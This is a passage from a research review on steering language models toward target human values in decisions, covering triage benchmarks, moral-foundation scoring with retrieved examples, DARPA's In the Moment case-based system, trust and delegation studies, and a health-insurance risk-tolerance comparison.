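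DecisionFlow beat the reasoning prompt by 12 points on GPT-4o, 17 on GPT-4, and 6 to 7 on the two Qwen models. On Llama it gained only 1 point, because it scored better on low targets but much worse on high ones. In the published version, Chen and colleagues added two baselines that use program code for the calculation. The better one reached 69.6% with GPT-4o, compared with 79.3% for DecisionFlow. They did not test weighted self-consistency, which had narrowed the gap between high and low targets on the original scenarios.

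### Farming and stocks: seven fruits, seven shares

These scores are in per cent, farming first and stocks second. The *DeLLMa* column shows whichever of its two variants had the better average.

| Base model | Direct answer | Reasoning prompt | Majority of three | *DeLLMa* | DecisionFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 / 60.0 | 32.5 / 53.3 | 56.7 / 56.7 | – | 72.2 / 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3 / 31.7 | 46.7 / 28.3 | 55.0 / 52.5 | – | 55.0 / 63.3 |
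| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.2 / 20.8 | 43.3 / 19.2 | 29.2 / 20.0 | – | 70.8 / 68.8 |
| GPT-4 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 38.3 / 23.3 | 27.5 / 25.8 | 70.0 / 61.7 | 74.5 / 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 / 26.7 | 56.7 / 24.2 | 48.3 / 27.5 | 44.2 / 26.7 | 76.7 / 64.7 |

The reasoning prompt lowered every model's stock score by 2 to 7 points. It also lowered the farming scores of the two smallest models, but raised those of Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4. The result for GPT-4o is unclear because the paper gives 56.7% in one table and 31.7% in another.

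DecisionFlow has a large lead here, but each set of 120 problems uses only seven items. The problems cover every possible choice among two or more of them (21 pairs, 35 triples and so on, up to one problem with all seven). Random guessing gets about 30% right. If a single ranking of the seven items determines every correct answer, a program that recognised only the best item, and guessed whenever that item was missing, would get about 69%. DecisionFlow's scores range from 55% to 77%. The sample stock prompt covers only December 2023, so a lucky preference for one share could explain much of a high score.

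### Which stage produces the gain

Chen and colleagues removed the scoring and the filter from the GPT-4o version, separately and together.

| Version | Triage, high | Triage, low | Farming | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 90.5 | 68.0 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| No filter | 88.5 | 30.5 | 59.2 | 64.7 |
| No scoring | 87.0 | 19.0 | 47.6 | 62.5 |
| Neither | 84.0 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 60.8 |

On triage, the gain depends on having both parts. Without the filter, the average of the high and low scores falls to 59.5%, below the 67.0% from the free reasoning prompt, plausibly because irrelevant factors, such as how badly hurt someone is when the target is about conduct, bring the model's default back into the sum. On stocks, neither part matters much, so the lead there must come from something else.

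The filter also depends on a precise cutoff. The low score was 30.5% at a cutoff of 0.1, 68.0% at 0.3 and 37.5% at 0.5. Of the five cutoffs tested, only 0.3 beat the free reasoning prompt on average. The main results use that cutoff on the same 200 scenarios, so DecisionFlow's advantage would probably shrink on new cases.

Chen and colleagues also gave different stages to different models. They concluded that gathering the information well is fundamental, but their results suggest that the later stages matter more. With Qwen2.5 7B at every stage, the average was 68.4%. Using GPT-4o for every stage after information extraction raised it to 76.5%, and using it for extraction too added less than 3 points. Human reviewers of 80 worked cases also found most of the mistakes in scoring and filtering, which were right 80% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for the other stages.

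The paper doesn't report how many model calls each decision took. Its printed triage prompts imply at least four, and more when there are several factors, since the filter prompt handles one factor at a time. With these prompts, a triage decision took about 9,700 tokens and 28 seconds, against 500 tokens and 2 seconds for the reasoning prompt. Three reasoned votes would use only about 1,500 tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra computation. Putting all four steps into one prompt didn't work because GPT-4o tended to skip the intermediate steps.

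### How reasoning can fail to help

When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning can lead it back to its default values. In one example from the single-prompt version, patient A is under anaesthetic, about to have surgery, when patient B arrives needing a simpler operation. The target was high continuing care, and the prompt explained that current patients come first. The model still recommended operating on B, because "maximizing the number of lives saved is critical".

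Reasoning may also change the preferences a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that reasoning shifted models' expressed values towards order, achievement and tradition. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that, in risky choices, reasoning models come closer than conversational ones to maximising the expected payoff, which would make them worse at matching a cautious person's decisions.

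Another possibility is that the model has effectively chosen before it reasons, and the reasoning text only justifies the choice. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that this was largely true when models decided whether to comply with a request. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, comparing little or no reasoning with more reasoning. The verdict changed on 1% to 9% of scenarios, and the ethical theory the model gave as its basis changed on 9% to 19%. Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. The evidence for this is thin, because the named theory also changed between repeated runs in the same mode, on 4 to 22 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used only 33 reasoning tokens on average, which leaves little room for deliberation. Madur gave the models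 no target to follow, so reasoning might still change more verdicts when there is one.

Training can make reasoning more useful. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) used the data behind Kaleido to ask models whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or does neither. Llama 3 8B scored 62.4% with a reasoning prompt and 77.1% after fine-tuning on bare answers. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own explanations, described in the paper as human-written, gave 78.7%, while explanations written by GPT-4.1 Mini gave 76.9%, no improvement on bare answers. Reinforcement learning, which let the model write its own reasoning and rewarded only correct final answers, reached 81.1%. The ranking was the same on Qwen2.5 7B. Zhang and colleagues did not test direct answers without training, so the results don't isolate the effect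 of the reasoning prompt. A second model, shown only the untrained Llama's reasoning, reached Llama's answer just 77% of the time.

### Stated costs, with and without reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from targets that require a calculation. In the emergency-triage study, Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the probability threshold itself instead of the cost ratio. With reasoning off, most models still stayed within a narrow range of thresholds, so converting the ratio into a threshold wasn't their only difficulty.

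In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this more fully on six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets, including medical, financial and educational ones. In one case, the model decides whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the risk above 9.1%. If it reports a 40% risk and withholds support, it contradicts itself. Each case was combined with five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting them, and repeated twice, which gave 16,000 prompts for each prompting method.

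When the models answered directly, each contradicted its own stated probability in between a quarter and a half of its decisions. A reasoning prompt cut this to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The three smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases with a reasoning prompt or a worked example.

Fine-tuning LoRA adapters to write out the calculation brought the error of the three larger models below 2%, but only when the costs were presented in a way they had seen in training. When a whole type of presentation was new, three of the six fine-tuned models did worse than the same models with only a reasoning prompt. Adapters trained to answer directly made errors in 16% to 43% of these unfamiliar cases, so for the three larger models, a reasoning prompt worked better than training to answer directly.

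Reasoning helped less with two related problems. Stating the costs changed the models' estimates of the risk, although the evidence was the same, and a reasoning prompt did not reliably prevent this. Models also often failed to notice when Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues replaced a necessary cost with an irrelevant sentence. With direct prompting, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. With reasoning prompts or worked examples, they did so in at most 87%. Adapters trained to give short answers were right in 85% to 99.7% of cases, and adapters trained to reason never did better.

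*UtilityBench* (2026) found a similar limit in four models that had to either answer each question or decline, with different penalties for different errors. With reasoning switched on, the models answered more questions correctly but also answered more that they should have declined, so their penalty-weighted scores did not consistently improve.

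## Moral questions and response preferences: retrieved examples used in two ways

In DecisionFlow, the model scores the facts of a case and then picks an option itself. Adams and colleagues instead have the model score every possible answer on every attribute, with similar labelled cases in the prompt as a guide. A short program then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the target. For comparison, they also put labelled cases into an ordinary prompt as examples of correct choices. The cases helped a little as a scoring guide but did not help as examples of choices.

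### The questions and their labels

The moral questions come from the Reddit forum AskReddit. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) fed them to three chatbots and showed each reply to three crowdworkers. Each worker wrote a "rule of thumb" that applied to the reply, noted whether the reply agreed with it, and marked which of six moral foundations the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

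Adams and colleagues turned these marks into numbers. For each foundation, a worker counts as $v = 1$ if the rule involves the foundation and the reply agrees with the rule, $-1$ if the reply disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The reply's label for that foundation is

$$\ell = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + 3}{6}$$

which can take seven values from 0 to 1. One question asks whether it is better to break up with a partner amicably or to burn all your bridges. Answer A favours staying friends and answer B favours burning bridges. The workers' marks give these labels:

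| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: break up amicably | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: burn all bridges | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The numbers count how many workers thought of a foundation and don't measure how strongly the answer reflects it. Answer A gets 1.00 for care because all three workers wrote a rule about care, and it would get the same label if it were only mildly kind. A label of 0.50 usually means that nobody mentioned the foundation.

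Different workers could easily have chosen different labels. When Ziems and colleagues asked new workers to judge existing rules, agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Only a quarter of the 186 original workers leaned conservative, and the liberal ones put more weight on care and fairness than on the other foundations. An answer's label for authority or sanctity may therefore depend on who labeled it.

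The second test set covers the quality and style of a chatbot's answers. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two responses to each prompt, most of the prompts being real messages to ChatGPT. At least three people rated every response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so these labels do measure degree. After quality control, agreement between raters was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same attribute here, with a correlation of 0.94, so few responses can match a target that is high on one and low on the other.

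Adams and colleagues selected 336 moral questions and 500 assistant prompts from these sources for testing, making sure that even rare label values appeared several times. The examples came from separate pools of 296 and 500 labelled scenarios.

### Scoring first, choosing afterwards

They call their method few-shot comparative regression. "Regression" means that the model predicts a number, and "comparative" means that it is given all the answers at once.

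If the target includes care, for example, the program uses BERT, an older language model, to retrieve five similar scenarios that together cover every possible label value for care. The prompt defines care, gives the five scenarios with their scores and a reason for each score, and then asks for one sentence of reasoning and a score from 0 to 100, in that order, for each new answer. The program repeats this for every attribute in the target and divides the scores by 100.

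For the moral questions, the reasons in the examples come from the crowdworkers' rules. HelpSteer2 has no such explanations, so Mistral 7B generated them from the response and the human rating by completing a sentence such as "The response is very helpful because...".

If $s_{ia}$ is the score of answer $i$ on attribute $a$, and $t_a$ is the target value, the program picks the answer with the smallest straight-line distance

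$$d_i = \sqrt{\sum_a (s_{ia} - t_a)^2}$$

The same formula decides which answer counts as correct, with the human labels in place of the model's scores. Take the break-up question and a target of 0.33 for care and 1 for liberty, which might describe someone who prizes independence and cares little about hurt feelings. By the labels, the distances are

$$d_A = \sqrt{(1 - 0.33)^2 + (0.67 - 1)^2} \approx 0.75, \qquad d_B = \sqrt{(0 - 0.33)^2 + (0.5 - 1)^2} \approx 0.60$$

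so B is correct, even though A has the higher label for liberty. A's label for care is too far from the target.

Now suppose the model gives A 0.9 for care and 0.7 for liberty, and gives B 0.1 and 0.3. It has ranked the two answers correctly on both attributes, and no score is more than 0.2 from its label. But the distances are now 0.64 for A and 0.74 for B, so the program picks the wrong answer. When a target asks for the highest or lowest value of a single attribute, the model only has to rank the answers correctly. For a mixed target like this one, the scores themselves must be roughly accurate. A scoring guide should help here, especially on the moral questions, because a model can't infer from the word "care" that mild approval from all three workers gets a score of 1.

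Most of the tests use mixed targets. Combining every label value for every attribute gives $7^6 = 117{,}649$ targets for the moral questions and $5^5 = 3{,}125$ for the assistant prompts. The program can test all of these with one set of scores, but an ordinary prompt needs a new call for each target. Adams and colleagues therefore compared the two methods on 60 random targets for the moral questions and 50 for the assistant prompts, each specifying one or more attributes. They also tested a "high" target, with every attribute at 1, and a "low" target, with every attribute at 0.

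None of these targets describes an actual person. Wu and Bodhwani argue that such profiles can show whether a model is controllable, but that separate evidence is needed to show whether it represents real people.

### What the examples added

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the randomness switched off and one answer per prompt. The two scoring columns average over all targets, and the two direct-choice columns average over the random targets.

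| Test set and base model | Scoring, no examples | Scoring, five examples | Direct choice, no examples | Direct choice, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 55.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| Moral questions, Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Assistant prompts, Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 48.5 |
| Assistant prompts, Mistral 7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 51.4 | 51.7 |

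The retrieved examples added 0.4 to 1.9 points when used as a scoring guide, but changed accuracy by −2.6 to +0.3 points when used as examples of correct choices. Showing the model all the answers together, instead of having it score each one separately, added another 0.1 to 1.2 points.

Adams and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage comes from the scoring and not from the examples alone. The table supports this, since scoring is 1.7 to 3.9 points ahead of direct choice even without examples. The targets differ, but the full set is probably harder for scoring, because its targets specify every attribute and accuracy tends to fall as attributes are added.

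The two kinds of prompt contain very different amounts of information, so this comparison does not show that retrieved choices are useless. For a target with six attributes, the scoring prompts contain five scenarios per attribute with a score for each answer, or at least 60 scores, each with a reason. The direct-choice prompt contains only five answer letters, each with one sentence of reasoning, from which the model would have to work out how six numbers trade off against each other. Past choices by one person with a simple, consistent habit might be much easier to learn from.

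The direct-choice prompt is at a disadvantage in two other ways. First, it appears only to name the attribute ("Strongly demonstrates care"), whereas the scoring prompt also defines it. A definition can improve accuracy. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), GPT-5.4 picked the best of four responses by scoring each one, and adding one sentence on what to look for raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Second, the scoring program chooses with the same distance formula that defines the correct answer, while the printed direct-choice prompt doesn't include this formula. This hardly matters when one attribute is set to high or low, but with five or six attributes at different levels, someone who understands the values could still trade them off differently from the formula.

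This may partly explain why direct choice got worse as targets grew. On assistant prompts, it fell to chance when the target included all five attributes. Scoring also got worse with more attributes but stayed above chance.

### Five samples and a larger model

Adams and colleagues also sampled each model five times with some randomness. For direct choice they took the majority answer, and for scoring they averaged the scores. They also ran this test on a Llama model more than twenty times as large. All these results are for the random targets.

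| Test set and base model | Direct choice, five votes | Scoring with examples, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral questions, Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Assistant prompts, Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Assistant prompts, Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

Five votes raised the small Llama's direct choices from 50.1% to 55.1% on the moral questions and from 51.1% to 52.0% on the assistant prompts. The first gain is larger than any from the examples, and it is surprising because ordinary voting had not improved results on the triage questions. This may be because the single answers here were generated without randomness. When a model writes a sentence of reasoning before choosing, its most likely wording may not lead to its most likely choice, and voting over several varied answers can correct for that. The triage study compared votes with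 a single randomly sampled answer, so it could not have shown this effect.

The paper reports that repeated sampling helps with scoring too, but its figures for one sample and for five cover different sets of targets, so the size of the gain is unclear.

The larger model made a big difference only on the assistant prompts. With scoring, it gained 9.4 points there and 0.8 on the moral questions. With direct choice, it gained 5.2 points on the assistant prompts and lost 0.3 on the moral questions. The labels probably explain much of this contrast. A stronger model can better judge whether an answer is correct or a poem is a limerick. But it can't predict which rules three crowdworkers wrote about a chatbot's reply, so even a reader with perfect moral judgment might score well below 100% on the moral questions. Nobody has measured how well people do on this test, so it is hard to say how much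 of the shortfall comes from the models.

### Why scoring weakens the pull toward "high" answers

When given no target, the base models favoured answers with high labels, as they had on the triage questions. They still did so to some extent when the prompt asked for low-labelled answers. Adams and colleagues found that direct choice "notably struggles" with the low target, while scoring did about equally well on both targets.

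This is because, with two answers and a single attribute, the program picks the higher-scoring answer when the target is 1 and the lower-scoring one when it is 0. A model that ranks the answers correctly is therefore right on both targets, and otherwise it is wrong on both, so accuracy on the high and low targets must be identical unless scores tie. As on the triage questions, rating everything a little too high doesn't affect accuracy. With several attributes the same logic applies, but the symmetry is only approximate.

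So equal accuracy on high and low targets is mostly a property of the formula. Random scores would produce it too, so it doesn't show that the scores are good.

Generous scoring does cause errors for intermediate targets. Suppose the target is 0.5 and two answers have labels of 0.17 and 0.67. The second answer is closer, but if the model rates both 0.2 too high, at 0.37 and 0.87, the program picks the first. Models tend to err in this direction. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and varied from run to run. Examples with known scores should reduce the bunching, and averaging over samples should reduce the variation.

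### Kaleido and reward models

In the triage tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, Kaleido's lead over direct prompting could have come from its training on values or from scoring the answers. The new tests compare Kaleido with an ordinary language model that also scores the answers, and the ordinary model did better. Kaleido only matched direct choice and was barely above chance, although the 3-billion-parameter version used here is about as large as the small Llama.

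Scoring can therefore work without training on values, at least when the prompt includes examples. But scoring is not enough by itself, since Kaleido's answers went through the same distance formula. On the triage questions, the target was always one attribute at its highest or lowest level, so Kaleido only had to rank the options. Here it had to produce numbers that matched a count of crowdworkers' remarks, with no examples to show how that count worked. Adams and colleagues also used Kaleido's judgement of whether an answer supports or opposes a value, but not its judgement of whether the value is relevant. The relevance judgement might have helped with labels that depend on whether anyone thought of the value.

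Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, did no better than chance on average. A reward model gives each response a single score for overall quality. The score doesn't depend on the target, so the model picks the same response for every target. On the assistant prompts, the two reward models were far more accurate on the high target than on the low one, as one would expect of models trained to prefer helpful and correct answers.

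### How far above chance?

A random choice between two answers is right half the time, though some of the moral questions may have three answers, which would lower this slightly. The best result on the moral questions, 58.9%, is 18% of the way from 50% to a perfect score, and the best on the assistant prompts, 68.4%, is 37% of the way.

A program can cover some of that distance without following the target at all. Suppose two answers have care labels of 0.67 and 1.00. The first is closer to five of the seven possible care targets, the second is closer to one, and they tie on the other. More generally, when all targets count equally, the answer whose labels are nearer to 0.5 is correct more often. On the break-up question, a program that always chose A would be right for 60% of the targets that specify all six attributes.

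A program that ignored the target and always picked the more moderate answer would therefore score above 50%, perhaps by as much as the scoring method does. The distance formula also favours moderate answers, an advantage that a model choosing directly doesn't have. Adams and colleagues did not test a moderate-answer baseline, though it would be easy to compute from the published labels. Without it, one can't tell how much of the scoring method's lead comes from responding to the target.

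The error bars are also too narrow. The paper calls the differences between methods statistically significant because the standard error over all targets is below 0.1. But this calculation treats each of the 117,649 targets as independent evidence, although they all use the same 336 questions. If the model misjudges one answer, that mistake can lower its score on thousands of targets.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to handle this. The questions are a sample from all the questions one might have asked, and related scores should be grouped before calculating the error. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Here, all the results for one question belong together. Each question has an average accuracy $\bar{m}_q$ over the targets, and the standard error of the overall score is

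$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}(\bar{m}_q)}{\sqrt{336}}$$

The paper doesn't report how much the individual scores behind these averages vary. If their standard deviation is between 0.2 and 0.3, which seems plausible, the standard error of an average is between 1.1 and 1.6 points on the moral questions and between 0.9 and 1.3 on the 500 assistant prompts. The error for a difference between two methods is about the same if both tend to score low on the same questions (a correlation of 0.5). A difference of less than 2 or 3 points could then easily be due to chance.

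By this standard, none of the four gains from using examples as a scoring guide is convincing alone. All four are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but they are not four independent results because the two base models answered the same questions. The 2.6-point loss from examples of choices is borderline. On the assistant prompts, scoring beats direct choice by 7.0 and 11.2 points, differences much too large to be chance. On the moral questions, it leads by 3.0 points with the small Llama and 4.1 with the large one, so the advantage there is probably real but less certain.

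(Very small test sets bring a further problem, because the usual formula for error bars itself becomes unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. With 336 questions, this matters much less than the shared questions do.)

### Would random examples have worked as well?

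Adams and colleagues compare five retrieved examples with none, but not with five random ones, so their results can't show whether choosing similar examples matters.

It may not do so here. The examples must show every label value, and some values are rare. For certain attributes, only eight answers among all the suitable moral questions had a particular label, so the program probably has to reuse the same few scenarios for many questions, even when they have little in common.

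The closest evidence comes from Lail and Markham, who gave their judge model one example response with its score. Accuracy was 71.7% without an example and 72.4% with one, whether the example came from the same category as the new question, such as mathematics or safety, or from a different one. They conclude that the example anchors the scale and that its subject makes no difference. When they averaged eight scores per response, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and adding an example changed this by no more than 0.2 points. If the same holds for value-laden questions, random examples would do about as well as retrieved ones, and five samples might make both unnecessary. The test of examples as a scoring guide used only single answers, so it can't rule this out.

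The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 2B, given five examples in the prompt, scored 91.5% on a test of whether sentences are subjective when the examples were similar, and 68.0% when they were random. On school maths problems, *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) found that similar examples were not reliably better than random ones and were sometimes significantly worse.

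Cases with similar wording can also involve different values, as the warehouse fire showed. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a retrieval method that considers how groups differ in their values as well as how similar the cases are.

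## Battlefield triage and health insurance: case-based reasoning against language models

Retrieval can also work without a language model, as in case-based reasoning. The US defence programme In the Moment funded both a case-based decision-maker and the language model methods of Hu and colleagues and of Adams and colleagues. Some of the programme's researchers later tested case-based reasoning and prompted language models on the same health insurance questions.

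### One programme, two kinds of decision-maker

In the Moment is a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would each build decision-makers, Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure the attributes of human decision-makers, and CACI would run the evaluation. The teams started with triage in small military units. The programme manager, Matt Turek, expected this to need methods that "do not rely primarily on training data", because he thought methods that do were brittle.

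The programme's final goal is for people to delegate decisions to algorithms, and matching a medic's choices is a means to that goal. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm. The teams were to produce a numerical alignment score for each pair of person and system, and CACI would test whether a higher score made people more willing to delegate.

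Kitware used language models, and its work includes the weighted voting and comparative regression described in earlier sections. Parallax built the case-based system with Drexel University and the company Knexus Research.

### How the case-based system chooses

*Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* (Molineaux, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system. It first builds a library from decisions whose attribute values are known. For each decision, it stores the situation, the choice, the attribute value and an analysis of the choice.

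*Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, by Rauch, Addison and colleagues, describes the tools behind that analysis. A simulation plays out the possible consequences of a choice many times, a set of rules of thumb imitates quick human judgment, and a network of probabilities estimates unobserved facts. The system adds the results to the features it uses to compare cases, then learns how much each feature should count towards similarity.

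When a new question arrives, the system takes each option $d$ in turn and finds the stored choices most similar to it, $N(d)$. It estimates the option's attribute value as a weighted average of their labels $t_i$, then picks the option whose estimate is closest to the target $t^*$:

$$\hat{t}(d) = \frac{\sum_{i \in N(d)} s_i\, t_i}{\sum_{i \in N(d)} s_i}, \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\min_d \left|\hat{t}(d) - t^*\right|$$

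Here $s_i$ is the weight of stored choice $i$ in the average.

Take the warehouse fire again, with two features per patient. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and so does blame, where 0 means none, 0.5 carelessness and 1 deliberate harm. Patient A, the smoker, has severity 0.9 and blame 0.5. Patient B, who went back for a colleague, has severity 0.2 and blame 0. The library holds four past choices:

| Patient whom the medic treated first | Severity | Blame | Moral desert label |
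|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander at an explosion | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Cook who misjudged a hot pan | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Driver who was texting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Climber who ignored a warning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose the system has learned weights of 0.1 for severity and 0.9 for blame. Patient A's two nearest cases are then the driver, at a distance of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.06, and the climber, at 0.16. If each counts in inverse proportion to its distance, the estimate for A is 0.15. Patient B's nearest cases are the bystander and the cook, which give an estimate of 0.84. The system therefore sends B when the target is 1 and A when the target is 0.

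Equal weights reverse the result. A's nearest cases are now the bystander and the cook, who were about as badly hurt, so its estimate rises to 0.80. B's nearest are the climber and the driver, and its estimate falls to 0.22. The system would send the smoker for a high target. Learned weights can therefore keep the system from retrieving cases that are similar in the wrong respect, if there are enough labelled cases to learn them from.

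The last step is the same as in Kitware's comparative regression, but the scores come from the labels of past choices instead of from a language model. This makes the case-based system easy to inspect, since a medic who disagrees with a decision can look at the cases behind it. Rauch and colleagues consider this a main advantage over neural networks, whose decisions have to be explained afterwards. A drawback is that somebody has to turn the scene into numbers first, and in the example most of the moral judgement is in deciding that smoking next to fuel drums counts as 0.5 for blame.

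### Do people delegate more to systems that decide as they do?

Most of the programme's published studies test whether alignment affects trust. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of them, using both a language model system and a case-based one. It describes the language model as trained on simulated patient cases and able to retrieve official triage guidance. The method that Hu and colleagues published included neither this training nor retrieval of the guidance.

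An early internal test compared two ways of writing down a target. When the target was a single number, alignment scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems built to match it perfectly. Cohn and colleagues therefore switched to distributions, which record how often a person makes each kind of choice. They compare a person's distribution $P$ with a system's distribution $Q$ by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

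$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$D$ measures how poorly the second distribution approximates the first. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a medic saves the larger group in half the cases, a system that does the same scores 0, while one that always saves the larger group scores 0.31.

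A distribution keeps information that an average loses. One medic with an average of 0.5 may always choose the compromise, while another with the same average chooses one extreme or the other. A system that imitates the first medic would match the second poorly.

The first full trial had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. They rated decision-makers without knowing whether these were people or programs. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes, saving the most lives and favouring patients likely to recover good function. Cohn and colleagues say one reason may be that they had only about 12 questions per attribute, while they estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50.

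The researchers then simplified the scenarios and added injury severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer. In the next study, alignment on saving lives predicted both trust and delegation, but the results for quality of life were weak. When the researchers recalculated everyone's profiles using choices from a larger reference group, the relationship appeared for both attributes. Because they devised this scoring after the old one had failed, the new result needs confirmation with new participants.

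Later results are more positive. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tested four attributes: how much patients' responsibility for the situation counts, whether they belong to the medic's own unit, the medic's own safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with current ones. Aligned systems matched the targets significantly better than unaligned ones on all four attributes and on combined targets taken from real participants. The advantage held across language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek.

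All 64 participants in the trust test had military medical roles. When they had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned system, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. But the correlation between alignment and trust ratings was only 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in ratings. The results are compatible because people use rating scales very differently, while a forced choice needs only a slight preference. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives 85% as the delegation goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. That phase began in April 2025 and adds cybersecurity decisions.

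Other groups of participants show the same pattern. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot with 263 civilians without medical training. When the AI made the same triage choices as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI, which suggests they do little to persuade someone who disagrees. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) also links alignment to both trust and delegation.

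There seems to be fairly good evidence that people prefer to delegate to systems that decide as they would, at least in simulated triage. But Cohn and colleagues warn that a system matched to one medic could amplify that medic's biases, for example against patients with severe disabilities.

No direct comparison of Kitware's and Parallax's triage systems is public, and these studies don't show which approach matches people better. Cohn and colleagues used both kinds of system but reported the results together, and McVay and colleagues compared aligned systems with unaligned ones.

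### Insurance plans for Alex, Brie and Chad

The closest substitute is a study by Mainali and colleagues at Drexel, Parallax and Knexus, who reimplemented both methods and tested them on choices between health insurance plans. Several of them, including Molineaux, had built the original case-based system.

The questions come from a dataset by Sen, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Maker Alignment*. Datasets of value-laden decisions are expensive to create and usually small, so Sen and colleagues proposed extending existing ones, and extended a dataset of insurance plans. It has 20 types of question, on costs such as deductibles (what a patient pays before the insurance starts to pay) and visits to specialists. Each question describes a person's family, medical history, job and habits, and offers four options in whole dollars.

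Mainali and colleagues kept only the questions about risk tolerance and removed duplicates, which left 17,400. They drew 5,000 at random to train the case-based system and 1,000 to test all the decision-makers. They posed each test question for three invented people: Alex, who avoids risk (a target of 0), Brie, who is moderate (0.5), and Chad, who is happy to take risks (1).

The language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, received a paragraph describing the target but no labelled questions. They used weighted self-consistency, with five votes for the target and five against. With three targets there is no single opposite, so the program split the five negative votes at random between the other two, taking two from one and three from the other.

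| Decision-maker | Labelled training questions | Model calls per decision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 5,000 | 0 | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 10 | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 10 | 89.5% |

The three are statistically tied, since GPT-5's lead is 9 decisions out of 3,000, or 0.3 points, and the standard error of each score is at least 0.6 points. All three also clearly responded to the target, because a program that ignored it could be right for only one person whenever Alex, Brie and Chad need three different plans.

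GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4 does not, so Mainali and colleagues suggest that the task may not require complex reasoning. That seems plausible, since for Alex and Chad it may often be enough to spot the plan with the smallest or largest financial risk.

### The moderate target

Both language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, the two extreme targets, but much less accurate for Brie, a difference the overall scores don't show. GPT-4's overall score implies 67.6% accuracy for Brie if it was always right for Alex and Chad, or 71.6% if it was right 98% of the time for each. So about three in ten of its choices for Brie were probably wrong.

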